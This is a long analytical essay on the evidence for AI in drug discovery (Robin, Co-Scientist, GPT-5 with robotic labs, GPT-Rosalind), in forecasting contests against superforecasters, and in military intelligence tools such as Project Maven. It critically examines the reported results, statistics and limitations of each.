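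Human experts were less impressed. They ranked four AI systems' answers to 11 research goals, and Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the average of 2.5 across all four. Web search made a clearer difference. When Google gave it to the reviewing agent, the system stopped producing hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. This fits the general pattern that checks work best when they bring in new information.

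Robin is only partly independent. Its developers found that it almost always used its tools in the same order, so they rewrote it as a fixed sequence of steps, and the models now fill in the content of each step. Experts also have to write careful instructions before Finch's analysis is reliable.

### Drugs for the eye, the blood and the liver

| Experiment | Tested | What worked | Compared with |
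|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, dry macular degeneration | 15 candidates in two rounds | Ripasudil was the strongest | Untreated cells |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | 5 drugs | 3 | Untreated cells and one non-leukaemia cell line |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, no earlier evidence allowed | 3 drugs | 1 | The same |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, drug combinations | 7 combinations | 2 in both cell lines | The effect expected from the separate drugs |
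| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 3 targets | 2 | 2 targets that a scientist chose, neither of which worked |

Dry age-related macular degeneration damages the retina and is a leading cause of blindness. Robin used 151 papers to propose ten mechanisms behind the disease. It then chose to look for drugs that help a layer of cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. After reviewing about 400 papers, it listed 30 existing drug candidates that might do this. People tested the top five (ten, according to FutureHouse's own announcement), and a laboratory compound called Y-27632 increased the clearing. Robin used the results to propose more drugs. People tested ten of those, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

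The estimated size of the effect depends on the analysis. In the 2025 version of the paper, Finch found that ripasudil raised the clearing to 7.5 times the level in untreated cells, while a human analyst found 1.75 times. *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports that Finch's figure in the *Nature* version is 1.89. All three figures indicate that ripasudil had an effect, but a laboratory that used the first to choose between drugs could have chosen badly. Robin can run Finch ten times and combine the answers, which reduces random mistakes but not mistakes that most runs share.

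Much of the idea had already been published. Robin's search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 improves the same process in human retinal cells. Other researchers had suggested drugs of this type, called ROCK inhibitors, for the wet form of the disease. Silvia Finnemann co-wrote a 2021 paper on how ROCK inhibition restores the process in defective retinal cells, and she is also an author of the *Nature* version, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery*. Robin's contribution was to connect this work to the dry form and to find a drug already used in the eye.

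That step is modest but useful, because ripasudil's safety record could save years. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's developers said it was not a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously original move by a Go-playing AI. One of them, Andrew White, welcomed the complaint that the idea was obvious in retrospect, because he took it to mean that people believed the idea.

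Robin's other success, KL001, is more original and acts on the cells' daily rhythm. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) later updated *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* to say that, as far as they know, nobody had proposed this mechanism before. But KL001 lacks ripasudil's main advantage, which is prior use in people.

Oncologists picked five of Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked drugs to test against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Three slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. The most potent, binimetinib, worked at very low doses in three of four leukaemia cell lines. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that it had already shown limited benefit in a phase 2 trial in patients whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. They may well respond better, but the trial shows that a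 drug can work well in cell lines and still do little for patients.

Google then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three from the list, and one, KIRA6, worked. Other researchers had studied its target in this leukaemia, but not KIRA6 itself. The most sensitive leukaemia cells responded to one-eighteenth of the dose that the non-leukaemia cells needed. However, two of the other three leukaemia lines needed about five and ten times the dose that the non-leukaemia cells did, so a dose high enough to treat those cancers might harm healthy cells.

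One success in three is compatible with a true success rate from 1% to 91%. More importantly, Google did not test randomly chosen drugs alongside Co-Scientist's picks. Many drugs can slow cancer cells in a dish, so the results don't show how much the system added, or how much of the success came from the experts who chose from its list.

Only the liver experiment compared the AI's choices with a person's. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested drugs for fibrosis (scarring) on organoids, which are tiny lab-grown versions of the liver. They asked Co-Scientist which of the systems that switch genes on and off might be worth targeting. It named three, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring without harming the cells. One of the study's senior scientists chose two other targets from the literature, and drugs against those had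 no effect.

The score of two out of three against none out of two looks good for the AI. But if the two successful targets had been scattered at random among the five, both would have landed on the AI's list with probability

$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}\binom{2}{0}}{\binom{5}{2}} = \frac{3}{10}$$

so luck could easily explain the result. One scientist is also a small sample of scientists.

The most promising drug, vorinostat, is an approved cancer treatment. It had already reduced liver scarring in rodents, although Guan and colleagues write that it had not previously been considered as a treatment for the disease. One of the scientist's choices failed even though drugs of that type had reduced scarring in two mouse models. Either the mice or the organoids may be a poor guide to the human disease, and this experiment cannot show which. The organoids contain no immune cells, which play an important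 part in many liver diseases.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

Robin and Co-Scientist both relied on people to do the experiments. In work published in February 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that mistakes are more serious in this setting than on a screen, because a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials. Software therefore checked each of GPT-5's designs and rejected any that the robots could not carry out.

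In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues tried to lower the cost of making a protein without growing living cells, a method drug researchers use to produce proteins quickly for early tests. They report that after six rounds of experiments, GPT-5's best mixture produced a fluorescent test protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe. The cost fell by 40% because each litre of the mixture cost about 23% less and yielded 27% more protein.

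The paper reports 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000 on 580 plates. The larger total may include plates left out of the paper. By either count, the search was far larger than people could have done by hand.

GPT-5 suggested several ingredients critical to the rival recipe before anyone gave it the paper describing that recipe. It also flagged that repeated measurements varied too much, and staff then changed some of the stock solutions to fix this.

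But people's improvements went well beyond the stock solutions. Between the third and fourth rounds, they switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the rival paper. Performance jumped in the fourth round, and nobody can tell which change caused it. The $698 figure comes from the earlier team's publication, so the saving reflects Ginkgo's better materials as well as GPT-5's recipe. The headline of Buntz (2026), *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, fairly credits both the scientists and the model.

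Ginkgo Bioworks could isolate GPT-5's contribution by giving a standard search algorithm the same robots, ingredients and number of plates. If the algorithm did nearly as well, most of the gain would be due to the robots. Either way, the improvement had commercial value, and Ginkgo now sells the mixture.

OpenAI cautions that it has shown the saving for only one protein in one system. The task also suited an AI agent unusually well, because the robots measured the amount of protein, which was very close to the researchers' goal of making protein cheaply. Robin's goal was to save people's sight, but its experiment measured whether cells swallowed fluorescent beads.

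### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, in April 2026 and updated it in June. Approved organisations worldwide have had access to it since September. OpenAI made the updated version by further training GPT-5.5, which is no longer its strongest general model. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
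|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Predicting a molecule's potency and toxicity, and deciding how to improve it | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of realistic genetic and other biological data | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| LabWorkBench | Predicting how a change to a laboratory procedure affects the result | 63.2% | 55.8% |

GPT-Rosalind's gain on laboratory work is substantial. Its other two gains, on the tests closest to drug design and to long-horizon work, are small, and it still scores below 30% on both. However, it used 31% less text than GPT-5.5 on GeneBench, which makes it cheaper to run. At launch, it beat the older GPT-5.4 on only six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a public benchmark.

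In *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), OpenAI's Joy Jiao says that outside experts wrote the marking schemes for the company's own tests and that GPT-5.5 did the marking. The article also notes that GPT-Rosalind came first on a broader OpenAI benchmark that left out Anthropic's models. OpenAI plans to put parts of several tests on independent leaderboards.

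In a test with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, OpenAI used unpublished RNA sequences to compare the model with 57 past scores from human experts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the best of the model's ten attempts beat 95% of the experts at predicting what a sequence does and about 84% at designing new ones.

Taking the best of ten attempts inflates the model's ranking, though. The best of ten randomly chosen human scores would, on average, beat about 91% ($10/11$) of the group. By that standard, GPT-Rosalind was a little better than a typical expert at prediction and a little worse at design. The model would compare more favorably if the human scores were also people's best attempts.

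OpenAI names Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and Novo Nordisk among the organisations working with GPT-Rosalind, but its announcements don't include a measured saving in time or cost from any of them. Novo Nordisk's representative welcomed "the opportunity to explore" what the model can do. This is early field use and isn't yet evidence of acceleration.

### Are ideas or experiments the scarce input?

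The main objection to all these systems is that drug researchers have never lacked ideas, so extra ones would mostly wait for tests and trials. Researchers lack laboratory tests that predict what will happen in people, animals that get the same diseases as people, and patients for trials. FutureHouse took two and a half months to go from the first concept of Robin to a finished paper, whereas a single phase 3 trial like rentosertib's follows each patient for a year.

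The experiments support much of this. Binimetinib did better in cells than it had in patients. Guan and colleagues attribute the lack of treatments for liver fibrosis to poor disease models rather than a shortage of hypotheses. ITIF, a Washington think tank, is more hopeful about Robin in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026), but argues that the benefits depend on better data, infrastructure, regulation and incentives.

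OpenAI argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of biology and that robots can remove it. This is plausible for making proteins, but when a test is misleading, robots would only produce misleading results faster.

Good ideas can reduce the number of experiments that laboratories need to run. If an AI system can tell which drugs are likely to fail, laboratories can test only the rest on animals and patients. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) gives an example from immunology. Researchers showed GPT-5 Pro their data on immune cells, and it suggested an explanation and follow-up experiments that held up in the laboratory. They believe it would have given them the explanation within minutes of analysing the data. However, this is a single case judged in hindsight, and researchers also lose time when they follow an AI system's wrong explanations.

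Whether the reply works depends on what the AI selects for. Suppose a laboratory can test 1,000 drugs on cells, and 2% would help patients. The test passes 80% of the drugs that would help and 20% of those that wouldn't. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values.

| Change | Drugs that pass the cell test | Of those, drugs that would help patients |
|---|---|---|
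| None | 212 | 16 (8%) |
| AI supplies ten times as many ideas of the same quality | 212 | 16 (8%) |
| AI triples the share of tested drugs that would help patients | 236 | 48 (20%) |
| AI picks drugs that pass the test more often but help no more patients | 604 | 16 (3%) |
| Researchers build a test that passes only 5% of useless drugs | 65 | 16 (25%) |

The objection is right about the second row, where extra ideas achieve nothing because the laboratory is already at capacity. The third row shows the outcome the reply predicts. The danger is the fourth row, where the AI would look very successful because 60% of its drugs would pass instead of 21%, but companies would test drugs that don't work on far more animals and patients. The published results for Robin and Co-Scientist cover only which drugs passed a test on cells, so they don't show whether the third or fourth row applies.

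The present evidence therefore favors the objection, though it doesn't rule out better selection. Fairly small experiments could settle part of the question. Robin ranked 30 drugs, and people tested the top five. Testing the bottom five as well would have given a first indication of whether the ranking was better than chance. A proper comparison would send the AI's choices, experts' choices and random choices to the same laboratory without revealing which were which. It would need about 75 drugs in each group to detect a rise in the pass rate from 5% to 20%. Ginkgo's robots fit 78 mixtures on one plate, although tests on living cells are slower and more expensive.

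Researchers would normally have to wait years for trials to show whether the chosen drugs also help patients. Drug companies could get an earlier answer from their archives, which contain many drugs that passed laboratory tests and then failed. They could have an AI system rank old candidates without telling it what happened to them, then compare the ranking with the real outcomes. The outcomes would have to be unpublished, since published ones might have been in the model's training data. The archives could also help improve the systems. Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of access to negative results among Co-Scientist's main limitations, and a company with decades of private failures could supply results missing from the open literature.

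## Forecasting contests as a test of intelligence judgement

Researchers can measure forecasting better than any other part of intelligence analysis. A question such as "Will North Korea test a nuclear weapon by 31 December?" has a deadline and a clear answer, so researchers can score recorded forecasts. On questions like this, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

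Forecasting contests provide good evidence about forecasting skill, but they test very little of an analyst's other work. Analysts must also choose the questions, judge their sources, notice when a rival is trying to fool them and explain their doubts to people who have to act.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

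$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Some older studies add the errors for both answers, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* discusses one of these studies, in which random guessing scored 0.53.

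If an event's true probability is $q$, a forecaster who says $p$ will on average score

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero for anyone who knows and reports the true probability. The second is the unpredictability of the event, which skill cannot reduce. A perfect forecaster would average 0.25 on coin tosses but less than 0.05 on events with a 5% chance. Two forecasters' scores are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions or the scores are adjusted for difficulty.

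### Did amateurs beat analysts with secrets?

American intelligence agencies have not routinely scored their own forecasts, as Friedman and Zeckhauser complain in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman report in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many officials resist such scoring and prefer critical review.

IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded a forecasting contest among outsiders from 2010 to 2015, called the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE). Five teams forecast the answers to more than 200 questions chosen by the intelligence community, on subjects from oil prices to changes of leader in Russia. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained volunteers, put them in teams and gave extra weight to the most accurate 2%, whom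 it called superforecasters. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the project's best algorithms gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts.

Meanwhile, analysts were forecasting on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the intelligence community's market, for points instead of money.

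A newspaper column in November 2013 reported that the top outside forecasters had done about 30% better than analysts who could read secret intercepts. People have repeated versions of this claim ever since. One example is *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a white paper from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the forecasting project. The claim is based on a real result, but that result doesn't show what most people think it does.

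The result comes from Seth Goldstein, who managed ACE, and his colleagues. They compared the project's best method with the classified market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The method scored 0.15 and the market 0.23, a difference of 34.7% when calculated from the unrounded scores. But the method pooled ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, and the study had no superforecaster-only group. Good Judgment's own staff acknowledge this in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*.

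Much of the gap probably came from the way the project combined forecasts. Its algorithm gave more weight to people with better records, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. If ten people with different information all say 70%, the group knows more than any one of them, so the combined forecast should be above 70%. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into 84%. If the event happens, this lowers the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.02 without anyone having learned anything new.

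The classified market had no such help. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022), a review from the consultancy Arb Research, points out that the project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when both groups traded in prediction markets. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Another objection in the review is that Goldstein's team picked the winning method after seeing the results, but this matters less because several other methods came within 2% of it.

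So outsiders without secret information beat analysts who had it, though the outsiders' forecasts were also pooled by a better method. The result is still striking, and it's encouraging for the use of AI systems that can read only public sources. It doesn't show that secret information is useless, because a question can be scored openly only if its answer becomes public, and public information is likely to help most on such questions. The market was also an imperfect test of expertise, since analysts could bet on questions outside their specialty. A specialist on the Horn of Africa could bet on the rouble, for example.

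Comparing forecasts with written intelligence is harder still. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* tested the classified market against 41 reports and found the market more accurate. The reports used words, not numbers, so five analysts had to guess what probabilities the writers meant. Mandel (2019) replied in *Too soon to tell* that the result might reflect the analysts who read the reports. The analysts' own forecasting accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the forecasts they attributed to the reports.

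### ForecastBench

Testing an AI forecaster on past events is risky, because the model may have seen the answer in its training data or may find it through a badly filtered web search. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, an overview of Metaculus' analyses, gives this as its reason for doubting several claims that AI had matched superforecasters.

*ForecastBench* (2024) avoids the problem by using only questions about future events. The benchmark began with 1,000 questions from nine sources and adds new ones continually. Software generates the "dataset" questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of political violence. The "market" questions come from forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events, which makes them closer to an analyst's work.

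In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute, which runs the benchmark, expected models to match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably done so. The one-sided p-value for the difference between the leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, and the superforecasters was 0.41, so a gap at least that large would occur about 41% of the time between equally accurate forecasters. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

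These tests cannot prove that the systems equal human superforecasters. The human forecasts are also old, dating from 2024. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* notes that the superforecasters and the newest models answered no questions in common, so the result depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a race against people who left the track two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair. The institute admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

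Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters can see the current market price. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Copying the price is a sensible way to score well, but it takes no judgement about world politics. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 entrants scored worse than the price and that no entrant, human or AI, reliably beat it.

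That "none" doesn't rule out a small but real advantage. Dominus allowed for having tested 527 entrants, and a standard correction for that many tests requires a p-value below about 0.0001, which a small advantage could easily fail to reach. The copying matters more for intelligence work, because an analyst asked whether a general will defect seldom has a market price to start from.

### Metaculus tournaments

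Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a cleaner comparison. AI bots answer new questions alongside ten professional forecasters, without seeing the professionals' answers. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten best bots using the other questions, so that luck on the 99 shared questions could not affect the selection. It then combined each team's forecasts into a single forecast for each question.

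The score is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question it is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{probability the bots gave to the true answer}}{\text{probability the professionals gave to it}}\right)$$

so zero is a tie and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
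| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer score, and the interval follows from its p-value of 0.935. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The summer result is compatible with the bots giving it anywhere from about 6% less to about 6% more. The large gap of 2025 has gone, though the result doesn't prove that the bots and professionals are tied.

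The best professionals still have a small edge over the bots. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, compared with nine in spring. The professionals and the bots may also make different mistakes. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the average was close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Bots also compete against people in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, but he compares the Cup to an exhibition match rather than a strict test. The year before, he wrote that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

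### How the systems divide the work

Forecasting Research Institute describes Cassi's system in enough detail to follow.

1. It splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
2. It collects recent material and discards what is old or irrelevant.
3. Several models each make a forecast.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus' spring tournament, runs several research services at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle each question. It forecasts each question several times, combines the results and checks that they meet the platform's rules.

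Forecasting bots seem to do about equally well whichever news search they use. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, eleven bots used the same model with different search setups, and their scores were close enough for chance to explain the differences. This doesn't show that the bots would do as well without any research.

Combining forecasts helps up to a point. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals and teams of two to ten scored around −2, although the differences could be due to chance. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Taking the median of a group's forecasts cancels out errors that its members don't share, but the result is still poor if most of them forecast badly.

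The way a model reasons also affects its accuracy. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave models the same news articles with two kinds of instructions, and the models forecast less accurately when asked to write the forecast as a story.

There is less evidence about the value of everything built around the model. Metaculus runs plain bots that get a news summary and a single prompt, with instructions to consider the time left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. A plain bot won the tournament in early 2025. In spring 2026, for the first time, no plain bot reached the top ten. That suggests the more elaborate systems now perform better, but some may also have used better models.

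Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?* correlates the design choices of 48 bots with their scores. These correlations can't show whether a final check improves forecasts or whether skilled developers are just more likely to include one. Running the same system with and without the check would test this.

### From forecasts to intelligence judgements

Contest organisers choose the questions, whereas an intelligence service can be surprised by something nobody thought to ask about. Cassi's system writes its own sub-questions, but someone must first give it the main question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI at least equal to the top humans on standard questions, but lists conditional forecasts as an open problem. Leaders constantly need these forecasts, for example to judge how much imposing sanctions would change the risk of war. They are also hard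 to score, because the forecast can't be checked if the sanctions are never imposed.

Average scores also give little weight to rare disasters. A head of government might mobilise an army if the chance of an attack were 5% but not if it were 1%. Yet by the formula above, when the true probability is 5%, a forecaster who says 1% scores only $0.04^2 = 0.0016$ worse on average than one who says 5%. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was 0.020, more than ten times as large.

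Agents are useful for getting through documents. De Neufville describes one that read Amharic election results in the Ethiopian electoral board's files and, in another case, followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travel plans. He thinks a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. These are anecdotes from someone who works with the developer, and they concern finding sources, not judging their reliability. He also reports that agents sometimes misapply probability, are overconfident in their reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

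Deception is the largest gap. Tesla does not move its cars around to fool forecasters about its quarterly deliveries, but an army may well move its tanks for that purpose. Imagine that invasions happen in 5% of crises, and that tanks gather at the border before 80% of invasions and in 10% of the other crises. When the tanks gather, the chance of invasion is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 30\%$$

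If the rival starts to bluff, so that tanks gather in 40% of the crises that don't end in invasion, the true chance of invasion when tanks gather falls to about 10%. A forecaster who misses the change and still says 30% scores about 0.04 worse on each such question, twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. Two forecasters with equal contest scores could differ by far more than that when forecasting a rival who lies.

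The closest evidence on whether agents can detect deception is an experiment with faulty tools, cited by Wang and colleagues, in which agents missed plausible wrong values far more often than explicit errors. A deceiver supplies such plausible values on purpose. Metaculus or IARPA could test detection directly by planting false reports among the search results for a random half of the questions, then comparing how much accuracy people and agents lose.

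A government is also unlikely to keep a lead in forecasting for long. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so a government that asks thousands of questions a day could gain a good deal from AI forecasts, but its rivals can buy much the same accuracy.

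Even accurate forecasts may not change decisions. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals about why agencies had made so little use of the classified market and of ACE's methods. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market, whose funding ran out in 2020. None knew of any attempt to include forecasts from ACE's polls in a finished report.

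Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews, and decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities in 56%. Of those interviewed, 48% mentioned that people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were, and only 8% mentioned the lack of an explanation for the numbers. De Neufville nevertheless thinks AI could add explanations, because a decision-maker can ask an agent why something is likely and what would change its forecast. That might help with the lack of interest, but a better forecaster wouldn't change the bureaucratic politics.

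## AI inside military and intelligence agencies

American military and intelligence agencies already use AI in daily work, so the evidence comes from field use rather than contests. AI has probably helped them search far more images and choose targets faster. There is almost no public evidence that their judgements have become more accurate, and even less about agents that write assessments.

### Project Maven

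The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its fighting units. It began with computer vision, software that learns from labelled pictures to recognise objects such as vehicles in drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main partner.

The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System. It combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other sources on one map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. When a computer-vision model detects a possible target, a yellow box appears around it. A person checks the label, compares the aircraft or guns that could strike the target, and orders the strike from the same screen.

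Maven addresses a shortage of labour. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to view the images it collects in one day. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalls that before such software existed, people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET paper on how the Army developed Maven, reported that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the targeting cell from the Iraq war that began in 2003, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000.

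The paper gives no source for this comparison. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise, so the figure may have come from people who built or used the system. The paper also doesn't define "performance", which could mean targets per day, minutes per target or something else.

The two headcounts seem to measure different things. The 20 are the people in the newer cell, while the 2,000 are the staff whose work the earlier cell relied on. A like-for-like comparison would include the people who supported the newer cell, such as engineers from at least 21 companies, some of whom worked beside the soldiers. It would also have to account for two decades of better satellites and networks, which would have saved labour even without AI.

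The corps achieved its result in exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. No adversary hid those targets among civilians or built decoys to draw fire, and Probasco gives no error rate for either cell. The claim is reasonable evidence that a small team with Maven can run a process that once took many more people, but not that each person became a hundred times more productive. CSIS and Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* both took the figure from Probasco, so they aren't independent confirmation of it.

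Army leaders also hoped that Maven would let a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If 20 people split the work evenly, with one person making each decision, each would have an average of 72 seconds per decision.

### Speed and accuracy since 2024

According to CSIS, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, on the total of 13,000 targets in 38 days.

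The average after the first day was therefore about 320 a day. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets beforehand, so that day's total is weak evidence of how fast Maven finds new ones. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft and munitions, and Stanley himself questioned whether supply chains could support that pace for months.

An anonymous official told Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both figures without the measurements behind them. A gain of roughly tenfold is plausible, because so much of the old process was clerical. On Cukor's percentages, software that removed nine-tenths of the data-gathering would leave

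$$3\% + \frac{97\%}{10} = 12.7\%$$

of the original work, which is nearly eight times faster. The analysis itself would not have to improve at all.

Maven is in demand. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Stanley also credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

In one set of publicly reported tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps. It was less accurate outside deserts, which dominated its training data. Soldiers told Probasco's team that changes in the weather had also reduced an algorithm's performance. Operators sometimes switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy drop, an encouraging sign that they were still checking the results. The models have presumably improved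 since then, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published newer scores.

Even a correct detection can lead to a deadly mistake. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men inside died, and the third lost an arm. According to the survivor, they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

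Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If the survivor's account is true, the mistake was about who was in it and what they intended, which an image classifier cannot determine.

Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians in Somalia, where American forces introduced it in December 2017. Civilian harm rose afterwards, but this doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, since harm can also rise when a military carries out more strikes or loosens its rules.

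### From labelling images to writing assessments

Most of Maven's public record concerns computer vision, but agencies are now adding tools that work with text. These are much harder to check.

| Tool | What it produces | How a person can check it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | A label and a location | Look at the picture | Use in combat and some old test scores |
| Language-model assistant | A summary, translation or suggested plan | Compare it with the documents | Reported use in combat, but no error rates |
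| Long-horizon agent | Its own research plan and a finished assessment | Repeat much of the research, then wait for events | A few announcements by officials |

Maven's language tools let users ask questions about documents in ordinary language and build their own assistants. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. In June 2026, the Marine Corps added an AI tool for operational reporting, according to *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026).

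The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses images and maps for the American government, already circulates AI-generated products that no person has worked on. In June 2025, its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a standard notice telling readers that such a product "has not been touched by human hands" (Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says*). Commanders can use the notice to decide how far to trust the product, though an error rate would make it more useful. The agency has also started a pilot scheme to accredit AI models, which assesses how their developers built and tested them (Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*).

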